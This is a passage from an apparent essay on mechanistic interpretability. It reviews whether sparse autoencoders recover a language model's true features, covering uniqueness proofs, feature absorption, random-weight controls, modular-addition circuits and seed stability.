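4. The learned dictionary also has *m* directions, and rebuilds every activation exactly with at most *k* of them.

The learned dictionary must then match the original, except possibly in the order and scale of its directions. With 49,152 directions and 42 active at a time, the third condition would require more than $10^{147}$ examples. Leask and colleagues trained their dictionary on 300 million tokens. However, the proof shows only that this many examples is enough, and recovery may need far fewer in practice.

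*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data and relaxes some of its conditions. Not every set of directions has to occur, as long as the sets that include a given direction have no other direction in common. The proof still needs an astronomical number of examples. No amount of data can separate two directions that are always active together at the same relative strength, just as Sturtevant could not map two factors to different positions without seeing them separate. Interpretability researchers may be able to separate such directions by writing unusual inputs, much as geneticists bred more flies, but only if the network can activate one without the other.

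Garfinkle and Hillar's result also requires a limit on the size of the learned dictionary, because without one, every example could have its own direction. They showed that part of the original dictionary can still be recovered if the assumed size is somewhat too large. But nobody knows even roughly how many features a language model has, or whether its activations are sums of a few fixed directions. A realist cannot just assume that they are, because that is much of what the dispute is about.

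A perfect fit might support that assumption. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), if an SAE kept exactly *k* latents active and reconstructed everything without error, its features would be unique. Nelson and colleagues proved a version that allows for error. Two SAEs will nearly agree if both reconstruct accurately, the directions that occur in their codes are distinct enough, and those directions occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Researchers can estimate distinctness for a trained SAE because the condition applies only to combinations that occur in the data. Nelson and colleagues also proved that a perfectly stable dictionary can still allow different codes, as with the activation (1, 2) above. When they redesigned SAEs with these conditions in mind, stability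 improved greatly on artificial data, but results on a small language model were mixed.

### Why sparsity favours compounds

Even a unique dictionary might contain the wrong units. In the earlier network, which uses (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", suppose a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with separate directions for blue and square needs both latents at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the dictionary has a direction for "blue square", which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one, a single latent at strength 1.41 can rebuild the activation just as accurately, and the penalty falls to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour the compound, since it uses one latent instead of two.

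The same is true of any activation. We can think of a code as a route from zero to the activation, with each strength giving the distance travelled in one direction. The shortest route is a straight line, so the L1 penalty is lowest when a single latent points directly at the activation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this argument to show that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent for each *ray*, meaning all the activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's offset. Latents therefore stop splitting eventually, but the end point depends on which activations are in the sample.

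A small dictionary limits this tendency. Separate latents for three colours and three shapes take up six places, while latents for their compounds take up nine. With ten properties that each have ten possible values, the numbers are 100 and ten billion. Dorrell also shows that a dictionary can keep separate latents for properties that are usually absent and vary independently. An SAE could therefore find the network's own units at one size and merge them at a larger size, so researchers cannot assume that the largest dictionary describes the network most accurately.

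Sparsity also distorts categories that contain other categories. Suppose an SAE has one latent that is active for every dog and another that is active only for labradors. Dorrell proves that no optimal dictionary contains such a pair, because the sparsity penalty is lower if the labrador latent also represents "dog" and the dog latent stays off for labradors. A larger dictionary may instead replace the dog latent with a latent for each breed. Either could happen even if the network has a good general representation of dogs, so feature splitting is weak evidence that it lacks one.

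Dorrell tested this prediction on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of English web text used in training, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that responded to occasional French loan words in English was active throughout much of the French text, and a second latent was active only when the first was. The relations between latents held for the training text but not in general, which is a problem if we want latents to be projectible.

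### Rival explanations of the same network

A mechanistic explanation also has to describe how the units work together. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can reproduce the whole network's behaviour on some task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through all candidate explanations of small networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests as descriptions of the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activation space.

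An electronic circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. The gate computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if low means "true", because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. We need to know how the rest of the machine uses the voltages to decide which interpretation is right, because even more careful measurements of the gate would fit both.

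Several circuits, by contrast, could all exist in the same network, much as a cell can contain molecules that take over from a deleted gene. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence of something similar in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When researchers varied the inputs, their search found circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable in function. This suggests that the mechanism could be unique even though the list of parts is not, much as different DNA sequences can specify the same protein. Whether this holds for circuits made of features is still unknown.

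*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in three families of language models as they answer ordinary questions. The researchers tried every subset of each group and often found alternative subsets when a model was unsure of its answer, but fewer when it was confident. Uniqueness may therefore vary between answers from the same model.

### When any algorithm fits any network

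Researchers can try to choose between rival algorithms by intervening on the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one part stores the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2 and 5, then on 4, 3 and 6, and copy the state of that part from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now answer 7 + 5 = 12. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this kind of test precise. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if we can map the network's states onto the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching results.

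The mapping can make the test succeed whether or not the network runs the algorithm. Suppose a layer has a different state for every input. We could write an enormous table that lists each state with two values, the sum of the first two numbers and the third number by itself. To intervene, we would look up "first sum 7, third number 5" and put the layer into the state listed there, which we would have chosen because it leads to the answer 12. The test would succeed even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately. A different table would make it succeed for an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first.

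In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. They could even do this with untrained language models. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in the 1980s that every ordinary physical object implements every finite computation under some mapping of its states. A common reply was that a real implementation would also have responded correctly in situations that did not occur. Interventions on a network test for this, but Sutter's result shows that they are not enough to establish an implementation if any mapping is allowed.

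One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the activation space. This rules out the table but assumes that the network represents the algorithm's variables along directions in that space. If the network uses a more complicated format, the test could reject the correct algorithm.

Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argue that questions about what a network computes are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. A table fails this test because it has no entries for untried inputs. But a sufficiently flexible mapping could learn to add, and it would then pass the test even though the network was not doing the addition.

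It therefore seems reasonable to count the complexity of the mapping against the explanation. This fits Dennett's standard of compression, since a mapping that contains the whole algorithm does not shorten the description. Such a penalty would exclude the worst cases, but researchers would still have to decide how to measure complexity and how much to accept for a better fit.

Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic view that explanations need not be unique as long as they help us predict and control the network. They argue that success on a set of tests supports conclusions about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same tests but fail elsewhere. They accept that some tasks need less uniqueness than others. A simple classifier that separates two kinds of activation can work equally well after any reversible linear remixing of the coordinates. Steering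 may need only the right group of directions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual units. Two dictionaries could therefore be equally good for detecting deception but imply that an engineer should remove different latents to prevent it.

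## Experiments with known answers and random controls

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers can instead test their methods on cases where they already know the answer. They can study a small network whose task has a known mathematical structure, or plant features in artificial activations and see whether an SAE finds them. They can also run the method on an untrained network, where it should fail.

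### A network that adds on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and only much later in training did it begin to answer the others correctly. The team then worked out the algorithm it had learned:

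1. Turn each input number, *a* and *b*, into a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency.
2. Combine the two positions to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). For the cosine, the rule is cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which equals 1 only if *c* is correct.
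4. Add up these scores over several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer's total is 5 and the wrong one's is only about 1.4.

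The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The formula in step 4 also accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. If researchers have found any network's true variables, these sines and cosines are good candidates.

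Even so, researchers have given three different accounts of the network's middle layer. Step 2 involves multiplication, but each of the layer's 512 neurons can only add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues checked every possible input and found that the layer behaved as if it multiplied sines and cosines, but they did not explain how. One of the team later suggested that it used the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, and that the neurons approximated each square with short straight lines.

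The third account came from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied a variant that adds modulo 59 and simply averages the two positions on the circle. The average lies midway between them, at half the angle of the sum (or directly opposite), so the middle layer has to double the angle. Each neuron has its own angle φ on the input side and about 2φ on the output side. Added together, the neurons approximate an integral:

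$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

We can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the estimate was off by 3 to 5 percent. They then trained 150 more networks from other random starting values. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In those 100, the error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

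The outputs alone would have suggested the wrong mechanism. Averaging works badly when the two positions are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. A formula that includes this flaw explained 86 percent of the variance in the variant's output scores, while the original algorithm's formula, which lacks it, explained 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker signals that compensate for the flaw, at double the main frequencies.

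The third account does not strictly refute the first two, because the variant is a different network. All three accounts keep the circle and differ only in how they explain what the neurons do with it, much as the linear order of genes survived after Benzer showed that genes were divisible. Small networks also differ from one another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency while transformers use far fewer, and looks for one abstract algorithm behind these circuits.

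### Planted features

Modular addition tests people's ability to work out how a network computes. To test SAEs themselves, researchers generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They set up the test to favor the SAEs, for example by giving them exactly 3,200 latents and the right average number of active ones.

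One of the four designs tested, called TopK, keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for every activation, while the others let the number vary. When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had an overlap above 0.8 with any latent. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so a lack of information can't explain why the other designs failed.

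In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This matters for safety because a developer may care most about something a model does very rarely.

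The test is hard because, with so many directions in 100 dimensions, overlaps alone would make dozens of absent features read as strongly as one that is present at strength 1. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a less crowded version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of their features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a "child" can be active only if its "parent" is. They used dictionaries of only 4,096 latents because they assumed that a language model always has more features than a dictionary has latents.

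They scored each latent on how well its firing matched the planted feature it most resembled. This score, called F1, falls if the latent fires when the feature is absent or stays off when it is present. A perfect score is 1. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from the correct answers, but their scores show that the information was available along straight directions and that the SAEs missed some of it.

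Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that, as they packed the features more tightly, one SAE design explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. It had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right units, even when the activations really are sums of a few fixed directions.

The ranking of designs is less certain. In their experiments, a design called Matryoshka, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, recovered features best. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same artificial data, with different settings and a different measure of recovery, Matryoshka came last.

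### Feature absorption

The family trees matter because SAEs handle categories within categories badly. In one kind of failure, *feature absorption*, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. David Chanin and colleagues studied this in language models with a first-letter task. Whether a word begins with S is convenient to test because anyone can check the answer for any word.

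An SAE latent that seems to fire on words beginning with S can stay off for a particular word, such as "short", that has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction then includes the "begins with S" direction, as Dorrell's proof about dogs and labradors predicts.

Absorption is hard to notice by reading examples. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words beginning with S and specific latents have absorbed 100 of them. Every word that activates the general latent begins with S, so its label looks perfect, but the latent misses a tenth of the cases. The misses are also systematic. A "deception" latent with the same fault might detect most kinds of deception but always miss one, such as forged invoices, because that kind had its own latent.

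A classical geneticist who found carriers of a gene without the expected trait could attribute this to low penetrance. Interpretability researchers can test the cause of a similar failure by training a classifier on the model's activations to recognise a word's first letter. If the classifier works on "short" while the latent for that letter stays off, the network has the first-letter information but the dictionary has failed to capture it.

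### Networks with random weights

A method for finding what a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE. To score each label, they showed that model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it which markings fitted the label.

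In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both types of network about equally well. The labels' scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred.

This control suggests that SAE latents from a network with fixed random weights can have accurate labels because the network still treats the same token consistently. For example, an SAE can learn a latent for the token "file", but its label describes a regularity in the text that the network has passed along without learning anything. Heap and colleagues also found in small artificial examples that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their inputs, and perhaps increase it, but they did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

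Defenders of SAEs replied in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One participant pointed out that latents for single tokens are the easiest to label, and that all three sample latents the paper showed from random networks were of this kind. Others blamed the labelling procedure. The discussion also quotes a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, but could not make much sense of the rest.

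The data from Heap and colleagues support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from early layers to late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it generally stayed low. But spread alone is not enough evidence, because the control with new random numbers had high spread and meaningless latents. Better evidence would be a latent that responds to many different tokens *and* has a label that predicts which ones. An average label score doesn't show how many such latents a dictionary contains.

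The result may also be partly specific to language, where many meaningful properties are rare. Heap and colleagues cite earlier chess work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Partly random dictionaries

A different control keeps the trained network but randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, while preventing part of each SAE from learning. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures.

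One measure was the accuracy of labels, where guessing scores 0.5. Fully trained latents averaged 0.90, and latents whose directions had to stay fairly close to their random starting points averaged 0.88. The table gives the other three measures for one SAE design. "Best single latent" is how accurately one latent can classify texts by a concept such as profession or sentiment, and guessing again scores 0.5. "Editing" tests whether replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

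| Dictionary | What stays random | Variance explained | Best single latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay within about 37 degrees of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Every direction | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine when each latent fires, apart from its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

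Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random dictionaries match the trained ones, and that current measures cannot be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of SAEs. Dictionary size probably explains some of the results, since a few of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

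"Match" is somewhat too strong, because the paper's main comparison takes the best partly random dictionary for each measure, and no single dictionary does that well on every measure. Across 30 comparisons covering two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at classification with a single latent in 21, and at editing in 20.

The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, not zero. Each score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would fail the first part completely and pass the second. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore a gain of about 0.05, only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. In a later layer of the same model, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test there provides almost no evidence about which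 dictionary is better.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive of the three, but it is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this condition and still have an overlap of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 0.02, so training can add a lot of information to a direction while keeping it near its start. Raising the minimum overlap from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even this stricter limit allows a learned overlap of about 0.31.

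The soft-frozen result shows that a latent can do well on the standard tests even when its direction is far from any true feature. Successfully editing a model with such a latent does not show that the latent is one of the model's units.

### Which evidence survives

The random networks show that a good label need not reflect anything the network learned. The partly random dictionaries show that an SAE can score well without having found the right directions. They cannot show that the network lacks features, because they all came from a trained network.

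Reconstruction is the weakest measure, since the planted tests show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing more than 90 percent of the features. For other measures, a high score means little by itself, but a clear lead over a suitable control is still evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives some support for this for classification with a few latents. He trained 35 SAEs on planted features and found that those with higher classification scores had usually recovered the planted directions better. But with 16 latents to choose from, almost every SAE identified single planted features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average overlap between latents and planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

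Two other common measures did much worse. The first checks whether removing latents can rid a classifier of a misleading association, such as between being a doctor and being male. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the planted features, and it scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The second checks whether removing latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its standard setting, its scores did not correlate with how well an SAE had recovered the planted directions. On a real language model, scores on both measures could fall as an SAE trained longer.

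The controls do not weaken the kind of evidence that supports the circle in modular addition. Researchers described how the weights produce the variables and how later steps use them, and this description predicted the effects of removing parts. A random network would not have passed those tests. Such evidence takes far more work per feature than an automatic score, so nobody has it for a whole dictionary.

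### From artificial cases to language models

Failure on artificial data is more informative than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs fail when the activations are sums of fixed directions, we can't expect them to succeed on language models. They also conclude that the SAEs are at fault, not the linear representation hypothesis. This is true of their data, where the hypothesis holds by design. For language models, their result shows only that an SAE's failures are not good evidence against the hypothesis, and both the SAE and the hypothesis could be at fault.

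Success on artificial data carries over less well to language models. TopK recovered nearly all the planted features in the simplest test, but on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are related, so nobody can design artificial data to match. The tests can show whether an SAE recovers a direction, but they can't show whether a network uses it, which is also part of this debate, because no later layer takes the planted features as input.

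A better check would be to build a known mechanism into a language model and test whether a method can find it among everything else the model has learned. The large study of depression genes had a similar check, in that its data did show the known effect of childhood abuse. Researchers have already built small transformers with known circuits to test circuit-finding methods.

Small networks also show how easily researchers can miss structure. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime number had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the algorithm was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had used the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. We can therefore multiply by adding exponents.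 When the exponents replace the numbers, a few clean frequencies appear, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle again. Researchers could guess the right coordinates because mathematicians had known about these exponents for centuries, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model computes when it deceives someone.

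## Repeating the search for features in the same network

If a network contains features and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find them, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Researchers have tested this by changing the seed, which sets an SAE's random starting values, and the dictionary size. Both changes alter the results a good deal. Either SAEs create many of the units they appear to find, or they measure something real imprecisely.

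### Changing the seed

An SAE stores its latents in an arbitrary order, so the twelfth latent in one dictionary has no special relation to the twelfth in another. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, dealt with this by pairing the latents before comparing them:

1. Compute the overlap between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second.
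2. Give each latent exactly one partner, choosing the pairing with the highest average overlap. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.
3. Make a second pairing in the same way from the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active.
4. Count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with an overlap of at least 0.7 each time.

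They trained the SAEs on the same text in the same order, so only the starting values differed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 percent had a counterpart in a second dictionary. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 percent did in a dictionary of about 33,000 latents. An earlier post from EleutherAI, the research group where both work, reported 53 percent for the same layer and dictionary size, so the figures may depend on details of the training.

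These figures are low if the aim is to list a network's parts, but they are far above chance. The Pythia activations have 768 dimensions. If we picked a direction at random and compared it with 33,000 other random directions, the best match would typically have an overlap of only about 0.15.

Training more SAEs does not turn up a counterpart for every latent. When nine were trained on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that label, a language model could tell texts that activated the latent from texts that did not with about 87 percent accuracy. Yet the latent's overlap with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A researcher who trained only one SAE could not tell from its labels that this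 latent depended on the seed.

Agreement also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and when more latents were active at once, but more agreement after longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on activity agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had found that over 90 percent of latents were shared. TopK SAEs can also agree more with suitable design choices. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used such choices to reach an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they call for researchers to report this kind of measure routinely.

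SAEs need far more training data to agree on their latents than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2 percent of its latents met the strict test for being shared with the reference. The share rose to 29 percent for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

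### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages depend on a rule for deciding when two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that comparing directions and comparing activity can give opposite answers. Even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents can point in the same direction but never be active on the same input, or point in perpendicular directions but always be active together.

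Their analysis also shows how a matching rule can miss a feature that has been divided differently. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for fruit, and another has three latents with the same direction, for apples, pears and plums, which divide the fruit latent's activity equally. The activity of each narrower latent then has a similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58, to that of the fruit latent. With a cutoff of 0.7, we would conclude that the second dictionary has no counterpart to the fruit latent, although its three latents together produce exactly the same output.

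The opposite mistake is to match latents that do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in two image networks. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed its partner's, and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

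In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder overlaps both above 0.7 failed. In the setting with the most passes, only 226 of 2,016 such pairs failed. A high overlap is therefore good evidence that two latents have the same effect in some layers, but poor evidence in others.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, separate latents responded to its letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can also leave no latent for the general category. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

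People cannot always interpret the narrower latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case from GPT-2 Small involving a property with only two values, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. At least ten latents divided this property between them, and most responded to small, separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size more systematically. They wanted to know whether SAEs find *canonical units*, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test completeness, they trained SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*.

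The paper classes a latent from the larger dictionary as *novel* if its overlap with every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7, and as a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually improves its reconstructions, which suggests that the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. Adding a reconstruction latent usually makes them worse, because the SAE then adds much the same information twice. A reconstruction latent therefore replaces the similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

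Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smaller dictionary of 768 latents. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had overlaps of only about 0.3. When this latent was inactive, the average error was 2.70 for the smaller dictionary and 2.23 for the larger one. When it was active, the gap widened, with errors of 3.29 and 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and its errors did not come only from latents that were too broad.

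These results fit the idea that a larger dictionary is a better instrument, but some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as we would expect if the larger SAE had merged "blue" and "square" into "blue square". To see whether such latents could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of another SAE. The second SAE was trained to reconstruct each of 49,152 latent directions from about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents".

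The direction for "Einstein" divided into meta-latents with labels such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model used the labels of each latent's meta-latents to pick the latent's own label from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Together, the meta-latents accounted for about 55 percent of the variance in the directions. This is impressive, because if the 49,152 directions had been random, four directions from a dictionary of this size could have accounted for less than a tenth. But the other 45 percent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist.

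The result also doesn't show that the network assembles "Einstein" from these parts. A network might use the whole direction as one unit and place it near the directions for related things because later layers should process them similarly. A counterpart to Benzer's recombination test would need to show that the network uses the parts of "Einstein" separately. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

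### Stable latents and shared subspaces

An average level of agreement doesn't show which latents to trust. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one dictionary, the study counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a direction whose overlap with that latent was at least 0.7. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder weights.

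About 52 percent of the latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries. About 10 percent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Stable latents were active more than twice as often, so the team compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions much more.

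Unstable latents also responded more often to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words, while stable ones responded more often to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents, compared with 11 percent of those for stable ones.

An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Suppose a network represents several properties in the same three dimensions. One SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one overlaps by more than 0.67 with any direction in the other. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two SAEs would therefore be counted as sharing no latents.

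Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features with no special arrangement and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the first 80 almost perfectly every time, but their latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents fit those of other SAEs well.

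The shared space in GPT-2, however, is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable latents filled about 60 percent of the dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would contain about 60 percent of the squared length of a random direction, so some agreement between SAEs was inevitable. The fit also held with far fewer dimensions, which is better evidence of a shared space.

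If two SAEs only divide a shared space differently, a combination of latents from one should often be able to replace a latent from the other. Li tested this in image networks, using weighted sums of all the latents in the second dictionary. For latents without a strong match, these sums reproduced the effect of removing the original latent at most 11 times in any setting, out of between 544 and 2,048 attempts. The test was demanding, since the combination also had to be active on the right inputs, but it shows that finding a shared subspace is not enough to establish shared functions.

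How much of a dictionary is stable also depends on the SAE's design. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2. In the JumpReLU design, each latent has its own learned threshold for becoming active.

| SAE design | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
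| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. The dictionaries in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance in the same activations, but the TopK dictionary has about three times as many unstable latents. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the SAE and not from the network. More training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

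SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights had a far smaller share of stable latents than SAEs trained on the trained GPT-2. Latents from a network with random weights can still get accurate labels, so a stable latent is better evidence that the network has learned something than a latent with an accurate label.

### Duplicates and blind spots

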